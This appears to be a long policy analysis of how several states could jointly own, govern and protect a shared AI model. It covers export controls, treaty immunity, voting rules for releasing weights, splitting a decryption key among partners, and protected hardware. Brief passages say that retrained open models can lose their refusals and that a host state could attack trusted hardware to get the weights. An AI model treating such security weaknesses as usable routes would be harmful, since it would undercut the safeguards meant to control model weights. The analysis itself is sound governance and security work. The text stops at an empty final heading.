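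An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a separate system for reviewing advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). The government reportedly settled the details in early August but did not publish them (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An allied state that wants weights from an American partner therefore cannot look up the rule that would apply.

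Other countries have comparable powers. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods lets a member state require a licence, on public security grounds, for exports not on the common list. If A were in the EU and D outside it, A could use this power to delay or block the export of D's copy. Transfers between member states normally need no licence, which is an advantage for a consortium entirely within the EU. In 2020 China restricted exports of recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

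### Inviolable premises

States have long used treaties to protect international bodies from their host governments. CERN has had a headquarters agreement with Switzerland since 1955, and also has agreements with France because its site crosses the border. Swiss or French officials may not enter its premises without its consent. A 2004 protocol among its member states also makes its archives inviolable and protects its property from requisition, confiscation and most other forms of seizure.

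If the four states' joint body had this status and owned the machines, A's police could not search them with an ordinary warrant, and A's ministers could not lawfully requisition them. Copyright owners would also find it harder to sue over songs inside the weights. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted ESA's immunity from the German courts partly because the claimants had another way to pursue their case, so a joint body would be wise to offer arbitration to people it might harm.

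In the example, however, an ordinary company registered in A holds the files, and the joint body's immunity would not automatically cover that company. Either the treaty would have to extend immunity to the joint body's files wherever they were and whoever held them, or the joint body would have to run the machines itself.

Immunity also gives little protection against measures that don't require entering the premises. The host can refuse visas to foreign engineers, require a licence to send a file abroad or let the electricity supply fail. The Swiss agreement reserves the government's right to take precautions for Switzerland's security. Such a clause has caused little trouble for a laboratory that publishes its physics, but a host would be more tempted to invoke it over a model that could find flaws in its banks' software.

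### Estonia's data embassy

In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre, so that its government could continue if an attack or invasion destroyed the systems at home. Under the agreement, which borrows from diplomatic law, Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's consent to enter the rooms holding the copies and cannot lawfully search or seize the equipment.

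D could use the same arrangement to store a copy of the joint model. A 140-gigabyte file needs very little space, and the copy would survive both a cut-off by A and a disaster in D. To run the model there, D would also need chips, power and a network connection, and the host country could interrupt the power and the connection. If a private company ran the rooms, its home government might still be able to give it orders, since the agreement binds Luxembourg but not, for example, the United States.

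A protected room in A's own data centre would be less useful. It would stop A from searching D's copy, but A could still forbid the operating company from putting the latest version there.

### A host willing to break its promises

Diplomatic premises are usually safe because every state has embassies of its own to protect. In April 2024, however, Ecuadorian police forced their way into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested a former vice-president of Ecuador who had taken refuge there. Mexico broke off relations and took Ecuador to the International Court of Justice, but the former vice-president still went to prison.

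A raid to obtain the weights would be even harder to remedy, because no court could confirm that the officials had deleted every copy. The operating company's employees could also let the officials in voluntarily, particularly if most of the employees were citizens of A.

The immunity would still change A's decision. A prosecutor or mid-ranking official could otherwise obtain the weights by a routine procedure. Under the immunity, A's courts should refuse a warrant, and ministers would have to break a treaty openly or act in secret. That should prevent many smaller intrusions, but probably not an intrusion during a war or severe crisis, when the model might matter most.

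The partners could also ask A to promise that it will exempt transfers of the joint model to partners from its export controls, admit the partners' engineers, give notice before any interruption and accept binding arbitration. University of Surrey researchers, responding to the June cut-off, recommend that countries negotiate access guarantees between governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. With such a guarantee, Britain could have cited a formal commitment instead of appealing to friendship.

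An exception for national export laws, like ITER's, would let a host escape its promise by changing those laws. A blanket exception for national security would have a similar effect. A could reasonably insist on some exception, but the partners could limit its duration and require A to let them remove their own copies while it lasted.

### The powers of A, B, C and D

Suppose the cluster in A uses American-designed chips, an American cloud company supplies some of its software, and only A has the weights. The United States is not a partner.

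| State | Through territory | Through companies and people | Through supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40%) | Seize or copy the file; cut power or network | Order the operating company to refuse the partners or exclude their engineers | Forbid the file to leave |
| B (30%) | Search its laboratory's records, but find no weights | Order its laboratory to stop retraining the model; recall its engineers | Withhold future data or equipment |
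| C (20%) | Search the licensing office's records | Order the office to stop signing customers | Withhold future data or equipment |
| D (10%) | Very little | Recall any staff it has sent | Withhold future data or equipment |
| United States (0%) | None in A | Order the cloud company to produce data in its control or stop its service | Refuse new chips; possibly claim control over exports of the weights |

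Only A can take the model and leave the others without it, though B, C and D can make the project less useful to everyone. The United States paid nothing, but it could have more power than C or D. Although it could not easily take the weights from A's disks, it could disrupt the software needed to run the model or delay the next cluster.

Choosing a European cloud company would remove much of the American power over companies but not the power over chips, which Europe cannot currently replace at this scale. That power would affect an existing model slowly, because chips already installed in A would normally keep running. It would more quickly affect a project that needs new chips every few years.

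If D received its own copy, it would have the same territorial power over it that A has over the original, which the other partners might not welcome. Splitting keys or machines among several states could limit each host's power without giving everyone a complete file.

A right to a copy gives more protection the sooner the copy is delivered. The American order came three days after Anthropic released its models. If the agreement entitled D to the weights a month after training ended, A would have a month to discover what the model could do and forbid the transfer. D would be safer receiving checkpoints regularly during training, before anyone knew whether the finished model was valuable enough to withhold.

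## Who should decide how a joint model is used and released?

Giving D an early copy of the model protects D from A, but also lets D do things with it that A, B and C may oppose. The four states therefore have to agree on who may run the model, who may change it and whether anyone outside the group may have it. They can reverse most of these decisions if they turn out badly, but not a decision to publish the weights.

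### Four ways to share a model

The partners have four main options:

- Publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model.
- Give each member state a copy under a licence, to run itself or pass to a national body.
- Keep the weights at one central body, which offers the members hosted access.
- Combine these in stages, so that access depends on how risky the model is or how old it is.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes two arrangements between publishing a model and hosting it. In a verified-access programme, only researchers with checked credentials can download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. In a sandbox, outsiders can experiment with the model but never receive the weights. A consortium could offer either one to universities while its governments held their own copies.

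### Why release needs a rule of its own

Partners who keep the weights private can still publish them later, though they lose whatever good publication would have done in the meantime. If they publish and regret it, they can do almost nothing, so the decision process warrants stronger safeguards against a mistaken release than against a mistaken delay.

Delaying release has drawbacks, particularly for outsiders who would have used or checked the model, and a model loses value as better ones appear. But the partners should still think hard about what happens when they disagree. The outcome depends as much on the default as on the size of the majority required. Suppose votes are proportional to payments, so that A has 40 per cent, B 30, C 20 and D 10.

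| Rule | Who can get the weights published | Who can keep them private |
|---|---|---|
| Private unless two-thirds vote to publish | A and B together, or A, C and D | A alone, or B with either C or D |
| Public after a year unless two-thirds vote to withhold | A alone, or B with either C or D | A and B together, or A, C and D |
| Private unless all four agree to publish | All four together | Any one of them |

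The first two rules both require a two-thirds majority, but B, C and D together have only 60 per cent of the votes. A can therefore keep the model private under the first rule, even if the other three want to publish it, and force publication under the second, even if they think the model is dangerous.

Unanimity offers the most protection against a mistaken release, but D, which paid a tenth of the cost, could withhold its consent to a harmless release until the others gave it a better deal on something else. Whatever rule the partners choose, they should need the same majority to change it. Otherwise a smaller group could change the rule and then release the model.

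A vote on release also means less once several states have copies, because each of them can publish the model without the others. Philosophers call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing against the others' wishes during the model's useful life. The chance that at least one publishes is then about 19 per cent with four holders and about 62 per cent with nineteen. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and governments that value the partnership might be far more cautious. Still, the others cannot undo sending a copy to a new member, so that decision deserves a large majority too.

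### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

Of the four main proposals, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, has the most detailed terms, including a draft treaty. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

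He bases his proposal on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Nine countries would found the new organisation: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models. Members would agree not to train very large models of their own without the organisation's permission.

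Only countries would vote, according to their share of the equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning roughly those that refrain from unauthorised training and from attacking members. Non-founding countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

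Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds. These include deploying a model, publishing its weights, passing rights in it to a company and amending the treaty.

Whether the two-thirds rule limits American power depends on who buys the 23 per cent. Shares that companies buy carry no votes, so each sale to a company raises the American share of the remaining votes. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote with their 10 per cent. Votes are supposed to follow equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries may not be members.

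| Who holds the 23 per cent | US share of votes if countries in good standing vote | US share of votes if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries hold all of it | 52 of 100 (52%) | 52 of 90 (57.8%) |
| Other countries and companies hold half each | 52 of 88.5 (58.8%) | 52 of 78.5 (66.2%) |
| Companies hold all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | 52 of 67 (77.6%) |

The United States could make major decisions alone whenever there were 78 or fewer voting shares, since its 52 would be at least two-thirds of them. To prevent this, other countries would have to buy more than 1 of the 23 percentage points if the countries in good standing voted, and more than 11 if they did not.

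The bottom row also applies when the organisation starts. The shares go on sale in stages, and unsold shares presumably carry no votes, so the United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes even if other countries later bought every share on offer. While it held that majority, it could publish a model against the wishes of every partner. It could also amend the treaty to keep its control after the sales.

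The proposal's main text would prevent this by also requiring six of the nine founding members (two-thirds) to agree to major decisions. The United States would then have to persuade five others, and any four members could block a decision. But the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The omission is probably an oversight, though a government that worked from the draft treaty would lose the most important check in the proposal.

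The original Intelsat handled the same problem differently. Under its 1964 interim agreement, the United States began with 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed support from members whose combined votes exceeded the largest holder's by at least 12.5 percentage points. Such a rule adjusts automatically as shares change hands. If there were 77 voting shares, the United States would need partners with another 12.5 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founders would have 19.5 per cent between them.

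MacAskill defends the American majority as the feasible option, because the likely alternative is a project that the United States controls entirely. That is a reasonable argument for letting the United States decide most things, but a weaker one for letting it publish the weights without its partners' agreement. With 52 per cent of the equity, it could block any release it thought dangerous, and it is hard to see why it would also need the power to release a model that all its partners wanted to keep private.

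The list of major decisions also omits the price that members pay for access, so the United States could apparently set it alone. This would matter a good deal because members would not get whole copies of the model. Each founder would hold only an encrypted part of the weights, and countries would otherwise depend on hosted access.

### The bridge powers' blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues, who propose a partnership without the United States and China, are much less specific. They would let the founding members decide whether to license the models, host them centrally, publish them or combine these methods, and they assume licensing only for illustration. They want members to share what they develop together, including industrial secrets, but keep the intellectual property they each bring.

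One proposal is that all members could share licensing rights, or that each member's rights could depend on how much it contributed. Under the second option, every member would still need the complete model weights, so its contribution would have to determine something else, such as how many users it may serve or how early it gets each new version.

Abecassis and colleagues also want the project's leaders to have operational freedom and to decide quickly, without a lengthy search for consensus. That would suit hiring and buying chips, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to release a model. A partnership's founding agreement could give the leaders freedom over operations but withhold the power to decide on release.

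They also argue that a group of states with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold the technology from everyone else. Whether this is true depends on what happens when the members disagree. If they had to agree before publishing anything, their differences would tend to keep the weights private. The argument would be more convincing if the weights became public unless the members agreed to withhold them.

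Leaving the choice open makes sense in a memo meant to bring governments together, since a fixed rule could drive some of them away before talks begin. But a small state that joins before the founders have chosen may be outvoted on the term it cares about most.

### Access tiers in "CERN for AI"

*Building CERN for AI*, a plan by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations for a European-led laboratory, proposes restricting access in stages as models become more dangerous. At first the laboratory would publish its models. When a model became too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to qualified firms in return for funding. For models that raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and offer only hosted access.

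Access would therefore narrow as the models became more capable. This is sensible on safety grounds, but it is a problem for governments that want independence. They would have the most control over the least capable models, which they might be able to replace with someone else's, and would depend on the laboratory for the best ones.

Under the plan by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), a board of government representatives would have the final say. Votes could depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. A separate board of independent experts would advise on whether to release each model, and the government board would approve significant decisions. The European Commission might also have a seat on the government board, with a tie-breaking vote. That vote would rarely affect a release, because a tied ballot falls short of a supermajority.

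The plan suggests that strategic decisions could need a supermajority of both the full membership and the founders, with the threshold left to negotiation. This would stop new members from outvoting the states that took the first risk, and it resembles the condition missing from MacAskill's draft treaty.

Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and get only lower-risk research and products that run in the cloud. If a member passed technology to an outsider without permission, for example, the laboratory could suspend the member's vote, restrict its access or expel it. These penalties would have much less effect on a member that already had the weights. The plan does not specify whether "access" for a full member's government means a copy of the weights. The plan's licences are for firms, so a ministry might have to get the model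 from a company.

Ownership is fairly simple by comparison. The laboratory would license its models, which implies it would own them, though companies that funded particular programmes could receive some of the rights.

### Belfield's American-led partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. He considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted partly by funding. He thinks all three risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the American government to decide, after informing or consulting the others.

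The allies would have what Belfield calls "voice" and "exit", meaning they could negotiate terms before joining, object to later decisions, and leave. He thinks this would force the US government to keep most of them reasonably content, especially because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

The threat to leave is most useful before training, when the project still needs an ally's money and equipment. After training, an ally without a copy of the model would leave with nothing. Belfield compares his partnership to the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that produced the F-35 aircraft, but in 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from that programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey had helped to pay for the aircraft's development and made parts for it, but none of the jets it had bought left the United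 States.

Belfield favours broader access than MacAskill does. Users in allied countries might reach the model through a central service, or the partnership might send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it to local users. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. Inspectors would check that the licensed bodies did not copy the model or train it for dangerous uses.

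The comparison with uranium has a weakness, because inspectors can weigh nuclear material to check whether any is missing, but they can't detect a copied file this way. They would have to look for signs of copying in records of who used the file and what left the building, and they would depend on the host for much of that information.

| Proposal | Who owns or controls the models | Who decides on release | What members get |
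|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The international organisation | Two-thirds of the votes; in the main text, two-thirds of the founders as well | Hosted access and a share of profits |
| Abecassis and colleagues | For the founders to settle | For the founders to settle | Guaranteed access, in a form the founders choose |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | The laboratory, with some rights for private funders | A board of member governments, by weighted supermajority | Full members: the most sensitive models; partial members: lower-risk ones |
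| Belfield | A partnership that the United States leads | The US government, after consulting allies | Hosted access, or a copy for a licensed national body |

### The case for publishing the weights

Open weights free users from dependence on a single supplier. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that open weights let organisations control their own data, adapt a model to their needs and run it where they like. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that the supplier of a closed model will build only a few "harnesses", the software that fits a model to a job such as programming. Anyone can build a harness for a model with open weights.

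Attackers already use advanced AI, so Microsoft argues in its letter that security defenders need models of comparable ability. A consortium could meet part of this need by giving vetted defenders hosted access, but vetting is slow and favours large organisations. Even ENISA, an EU agency, waited about three months for access to Mythos 5, and a small hospital might never get access.

Publishing models also brings influence abroad. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones. A consortium could offer other countries another option. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware for countries that want to avoid relying on the United States or China, but considers it viable only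 if those countries agree on common standards for buying and using AI.

Free weights do not remove every form of dependence. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give weights away to sell the services around them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* likewise attributes much of the leading suppliers' advantage to their infrastructure, safety tools and ability to improve products quickly. This might be somewhat encouraging for a consortium, which could publish its weights and still earn money by running the model for customers.

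The economic evidence is limited. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, and they infer benefits from research on open science and open-source software. They also cite GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which counted nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI in 2024, almost double the number from the year before. This count is good evidence of interest but little help in judging how much value the projects created.

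### The case for keeping them private

Publishing a model gives it to everyone, including people who want to misuse it. Some will deliberately strip out its refusals. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users also sometimes weaken refusals by accident when they retrain a model for another purpose. Standard tests may not reveal the damage. Researchers are developing safeguards that survive retraining and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but these methods are at an early stage.

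Licence terms are a weak substitute for control of the weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers reportedly adapted one for military purposes. Microsoft supports openness in its letter but concedes that modified versions of released weights are hard to trace.

Nobody can be certain before release what a model will enable people to do, and developers disagree about how much risk to accept. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic placed strict protections on its Opus 4 model in 2025 because it might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that did better on general tests. The comparison suggests that a consortium should agree on its own tests before any member has a particular model to defend. It does not prove that DeepSeek was reckless, because a model can do better on general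 tests without being more helpful for making weapons.

Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers should publish a model only if they can demonstrate that doing so is safe, and otherwise restrict it. A consortium following this rule would keep its model private by default. MacAskill's draft treaty may unintentionally go further. It describes a secure model as one that nobody can realistically alter into an unsafe one, and with today's safeguards, a highly capable published model is unlikely to meet that standard.

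Governments are moving towards restriction as well. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the American government was preparing measures against some Chinese AI companies and that Beijing was considering export limits covering open-weight models. The American industry has resisted. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories to a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions", including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon.

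In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. A national ban has to deal with files that people all over the world already have, whereas a consortium that has just trained a model knows where every copy is, so it could at least keep a promise not to publish. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. For a joint model, the right point is before the first copy leaves the cluster.

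### How much would a release change?

Both sides' arguments depend on how the joint model compares with open models that anyone can already download. If it is no better, publishing it gives criminals very little, and keeping it private mainly protects revenue. If it is much better, publishing it makes a new capability available to everyone.

Open models are currently only months behind closed ones. The Centre for Future Generations cites an average gap of about three months, calculated by the research group Epoch AI. Hedlin reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. A new consortium of bridge powers would probably start somewhat behind the leading companies, so many of its early models would add little to what was already public. The case for publishing those models seems good.

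A frontier model is different, though releasing it might bring the harm only a few months sooner. Those months could still be valuable. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a short delay in its release gives the software's makers time to fix them.

One possible rule would keep the weights private until an independent body found that an open model of similar ability was already available, or that tests showed an acceptable risk. The weights would then become public unless a large majority objected. The partners would not have to argue over every old model, and no single state could keep a harmless model private indefinitely.

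The rule has two problems. Two models with similar average scores may differ greatly in a dangerous area such as biology, so the comparison would have to cover specific abilities. And if Washington and Beijing did restrict open weights, comparable models might stop appearing, and the partners would then have to decide based on their own tests.

Much of Europe's interest in open models comes from a wish for sovereignty, which does not by itself require publishing the model. With a licensed copy on its own territory, D could also run the model without A's permission. Abecassis and colleagues predicted in 2025 that governments would press developers to withhold their most capable open models, and Uren's reporting suggests that they were at least partly right. That gives D a good reason to want its own model, but not necessarily to release it to everyone else.

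### Who decides on military use?

The proposals differ on whether armed forces should use the model. Abecassis and colleagues count stronger military capabilities among the benefits of their partnership and warn against basing defence planning on a model whose owner can forbid military use. MacAskill wants his organisation to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications", with a commitment not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. Belfield hopes that including allies would reassure rivals that a project was peaceful, because a surprise attack would be harder to plan in secret.

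When the partners decide whether to allow military use, they also partly decide who holds the weights. Military users have a particular reason to want their own copy, since few defence ministries would send war plans to another state's machines. Partners that allow military use will therefore face pressure to distribute the weights, and insisting on hosted access would exclude much of that use in practice.

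Partners may also have incompatible laws. Petropoulos and colleagues name Switzerland, a neutral country, as a natural founding member. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition that Germany had bought years before. A Swiss contribution to a joint model might lead to a similar dispute if another member used the model in a war.

The partners could let each state decide whether its own forces use the model, as long as they avoid activities that all the partners have agreed to forbid. They could require everyone's consent before any of them supplies the model to the forces of a country outside the group. A neutral state might still object to letting each partner decide on its own military use, and it would be better to find that out before training the model than during a war.

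### A member's right to change the model

B would get limited use from a copy that it may run but not retrain. Project Tapestry's partners will each have a national version, and Abecassis and colleagues expect companies in member states to specialise in adapting the joint model. Belfield would also let licensed national bodies retrain it. But anyone who can adapt a model to tax law can also remove its refusals, and a contract can prohibit this without making it technically impossible.

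In a comparable dispute, the United States refused to give its F-35 partners the aircraft's source code, which limited what they could change without American help. Israel negotiated the right to install some of its own electronic systems, so a customer with enough influence can get an exception. D might not have enough influence, which is a reason for the founding agreement to give every member the right to modify the model.

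The central body could do the retraining. B would send its training examples to A, and the operator would produce a version for B and host it there. This keeps the weights in one place and lets the operator test each version for dangerous behaviour, but B has to reveal its data and wait its turn. Alternatively, B could retrain its own copy, run an agreed set of safety tests before using the result, and report the outcome to its partners. Even an honest partner would benefit from those tests, because retraining can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

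The agreement also needs to specify what B may publish. If B retrains the whole model on its tax code and releases the result, it has in effect released the joint model, since the file retains most of the original's abilities. But a common technique leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file that is of little use without them. The agreement could let B publish add-ons, subject to a check for confidential data, and require the same majority to release any complete weights as to release the original.

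## Can weights be held so that no single state can use them alone?

A voting rule restrains the operating company in A only as long as the company obeys it. Cryptography can add a restraint that does not depend on the company's obedience, by making the weights unreadable until enough partners cooperate. This works very well for weights in storage but less well for a model in use, because a chip normally has to read the weights to calculate with them.

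### Splitting a key

The partners first encrypt the weights, which makes the file unreadable to anyone without a secret number called the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, while the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 gigabytes. The partners then split the key by threshold secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979. The method divides a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k learn nothing about it. Every partner can keep the whole encrypted file, because the file is useless without the key.

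Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. Suppose that the key is 9 and that any two of A, B and C should be able to rebuild it. The arithmetic wraps round at 13, like a clock with 13 hours, so 14 becomes 1 and −4 becomes 9. (Real schemes also wrap round at a prime number, because division then always works.)

1. Pick a random slope, say 5, and take the line y = 9 + 5x. The key is the value of y when x is 0.
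2. Give A the value at x = 1, which is 14 and so becomes 1. B gets the value at x = 2, which is 19 and becomes 6. C gets the value at x = 3, which is 24 and becomes 11.
3. If A and C cooperate, they see that their values differ by 10 over two steps, so the slope is 5. One step back from A's value is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 9.

A alone knows only that the line has the value 1 at x = 1. A key of 0 would fit if the slope were 1, a key of 1 if it were 0, and a key of 2 if it were 12. Each of the 13 possible keys fits exactly one slope, so A learns nothing about the key from its share, and a faster computer would not help. To require more than two holders to recover the key, the partners use a curve that takes more points to determine.

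The holders can also renew their shares without changing the key. They add a random line that passes through zero, say y = 3x, which changes the shares to 4, 12 and 7. Any two of the new shares still give 9, but A's old share and B's new one give 3. Someone who steals one share before the renewal and another after it cannot combine them to recover the key, although two old shares still work if their holders failed to delete them.

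Whoever creates the key could keep a copy. Partners can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that nobody sees all of it. Each holder can also check that its share is genuine. A harder problem is that A's company trained the model, so it had the weights before anyone encrypted them. Splitting the key protects the others from A only if training also took place in protected hardware, or if someone made sure that the company kept no readable copy.

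### Six of nine founders

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would use this idea, if it proves feasible, among the nine founding countries. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Read literally, this would not work, because if each founder held a different ninth of the file, any six of them would be missing a third of the model. It would be better for each founder to hold the whole encrypted file and one share of the key, with six shares needed to decrypt it.

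Any six of the nine founders can decrypt the model. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 56 include the United States and 28 do not. The United States needs five others to decrypt the model, but any six of the other eight can decrypt it without the United States. Any four founders can block decryption by withholding their shares. The founders can still decrypt the model if up to three of them lose their shares, but losing four shares makes it permanently unreadable.

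These powers do not match the voting rules. With 52 per cent of the equity, the United States can always block a two-thirds vote. Under the draft treaty, it could at first also pass one alone.

| Founders in favour | Two-thirds of votes (draft treaty, before any shares are sold) | Two-thirds of votes and six founders (main text, same date) | Six-of-nine key |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Can decide | Cannot decide | Cannot decrypt |
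| United States and four others | Can decide | Cannot decide | Cannot decrypt |
| United States and five others | Can decide | Can decide | Can decrypt |
| All eight others, without the United States | Cannot decide | Cannot decide | Can decrypt |

Under the draft treaty, the United States could vote to publish a model that it could not decrypt. Under either voting rule, the other eight could decrypt a model that they had no authority to use. In a crisis, each side could claim that the other was breaking the rules.

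A consistent design would let a group decrypt the model only if the same group could lawfully decide to. One way to do this is to split the key into two pieces that are both needed. The United States would hold one piece, and the other eight would share the second so that any five of them could rebuild it. Decryption would then need the United States and five others, as in the main text. However, the United States could lock everyone else out by withholding its piece. The proposal's stated reason for encrypting the weights is to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres, so the other eight might reasonably want a way to carry on without it.

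The alternative is to keep the six-of-nine key and change the voting rule, so that six founders could lawfully keep using an existing model if the United States withdrew or cut them off. The American government would probably find this harder to accept, but it could still veto new training and publication, which limits its loss.

Handing out key shares in proportion to equity would be a mistake, because the United States would hold more than three-quarters of them and could decrypt the weights alone. The founders would also have to add whichever design they chose to the draft treaty, which does not mention a split key.

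### What a locked copy is good for

Suppose that A, B, C and D in the four-state example each store the encrypted file and that any three can rebuild the key. If A cuts off the others, B, C and D can decrypt the model and run it on their own machines. Until then, D cannot publish the model or use it for a purpose the others oppose. D therefore gets much of the protection of having its own copy, and the others avoid most of the risk of D having one.

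A locked copy is also easier to deliver early. A might hesitate to send D a readable checkpoint mid-training, but sending an encrypted one commits A to much less. US export rules make a similar distinction. Sending technology abroad under end-to-end encryption does not count as an export if the sender meets certain conditions, but knowingly handing over the key requires the same permission as handing over the technology itself.

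The arrangement protects the weights only until the key is first rebuilt. When B, C and D rebuild it to run the model, each can keep the key or the decrypted weights and then act alone. A can do the same if the partners decrypt the model on the cluster in A to serve their agencies, because A's engineers then have a readable copy in the machines' memory for as long as the service runs. To share control of a working model, the partners need a way to run it without letting anyone read the weights.

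### Running the model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip meant to keep data hidden even from the operator of the machine. The hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the operator's software never receives. It also offers remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of what software it has loaded, so that someone far away can check it. The four states could combine this with their split key:

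1. The company in A starts the machine with software that all four states have examined.
2. Each state checks the chip's signed statement against the manufacturer's certificate.
3. Each state that is satisfied sends its share of the key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
4. When three shares have arrived, the software rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. It has no function for exporting the weights.

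The partners would have to send their shares again whenever the machine restarted, and they could set the software to stop each week unless three of them renewed their permission. They could also approve a program that serves the model but refuse any that exports it. That would help the nine founders too, because it separates the power to use the model from the power to publish it.

A small version of this has already worked. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined put an Anthropic model and the institute's confidential biology questions in the same secure enclave, another name for such a protected area. Neither side could see the other's material, and each could approve or refuse every computation. The test ran in under two hours. Serving a frontier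 model to four governments all day would be a much larger job.

The loss of speed from confidential computing is now fairly small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without this protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Protection reduced the output of well-configured models by about 1 to 3 per cent. The chips calculate as fast as before, and the loss comes from encrypting data travelling to and between them. Each batch of instructions took about 12 microseconds longer to send. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 batches per step, the protected machine took 2.4 times as long, but bundling the batches cut the slowdown to 4 per cent. Standard software without such changes lost 30 to 40 per cent.

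*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that the older H100 lost 4 to 8 per cent of its output. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited about 21 to 30 per cent longer for answers, depending on the model. Even the largest of these slowdowns would be acceptable in return for shared control.

Protection slows training more, because the chips exchange much more data. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13 per cent loss of speed, which would make a 50-day run about a week longer. They used only one machine, and a large run needs thousands of chips in many machines, where they expect protection to be harder. Their employer, Confidential.ai, also works in this field. But the figures are encouraging, because protected training would address the problem that A's company has the weights before anyone encrypts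 them.

### When the host owns the building

None of these benchmarks tested whether the protection holds, and Asad and Grunseid assumed that it does. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some trusted hardware, and manufacturers commonly don't promise protection against certain physical attacks. This risk may be acceptable to a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, because the company has little reason to attack its customers. But A is a government with laboratories and time, and it has the machines on its territory and can buy identical ones to practise on.

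*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI chips, says the gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist such a state is substantial but narrowing. One design in the survey adds a guard processor that encrypts the AI chip's data and, when it detects an intrusion, wipes its secrets, permanently blowing fuses if necessary.

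Wiping suits model weights particularly well because the partners have encrypted copies elsewhere. They can set the machine to erase itself at the slightest suspicion, and would lose only some hardware and a few days of service.

Attestation also makes the partners depend on the chip's manufacturer, whose certificate they use to check that a statement is genuine. Intel and Nvidia, which made the hardware in Asad and Grunseid's tests, are both American. If the American government could compel a manufacturer to certify false statements or sign altered software for the chip, it might obtain the weights without entering the building. This risk matters for the Forethought proposal, which would put half the computing power in the United States but is meant to protect the other founders from that country in particular.

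The partners could reduce the risk by posting their own staff in the machine hall, sealing the equipment and inspecting it without notice. They could also choose a host with little interest in using the model alone. These measures would make a secret attack by A much harder but would do less against an open seizure. A could then remove the foreign staff and work on the machines without hurry, unless the machines wiped themselves first.

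### Calculating without reading the weights

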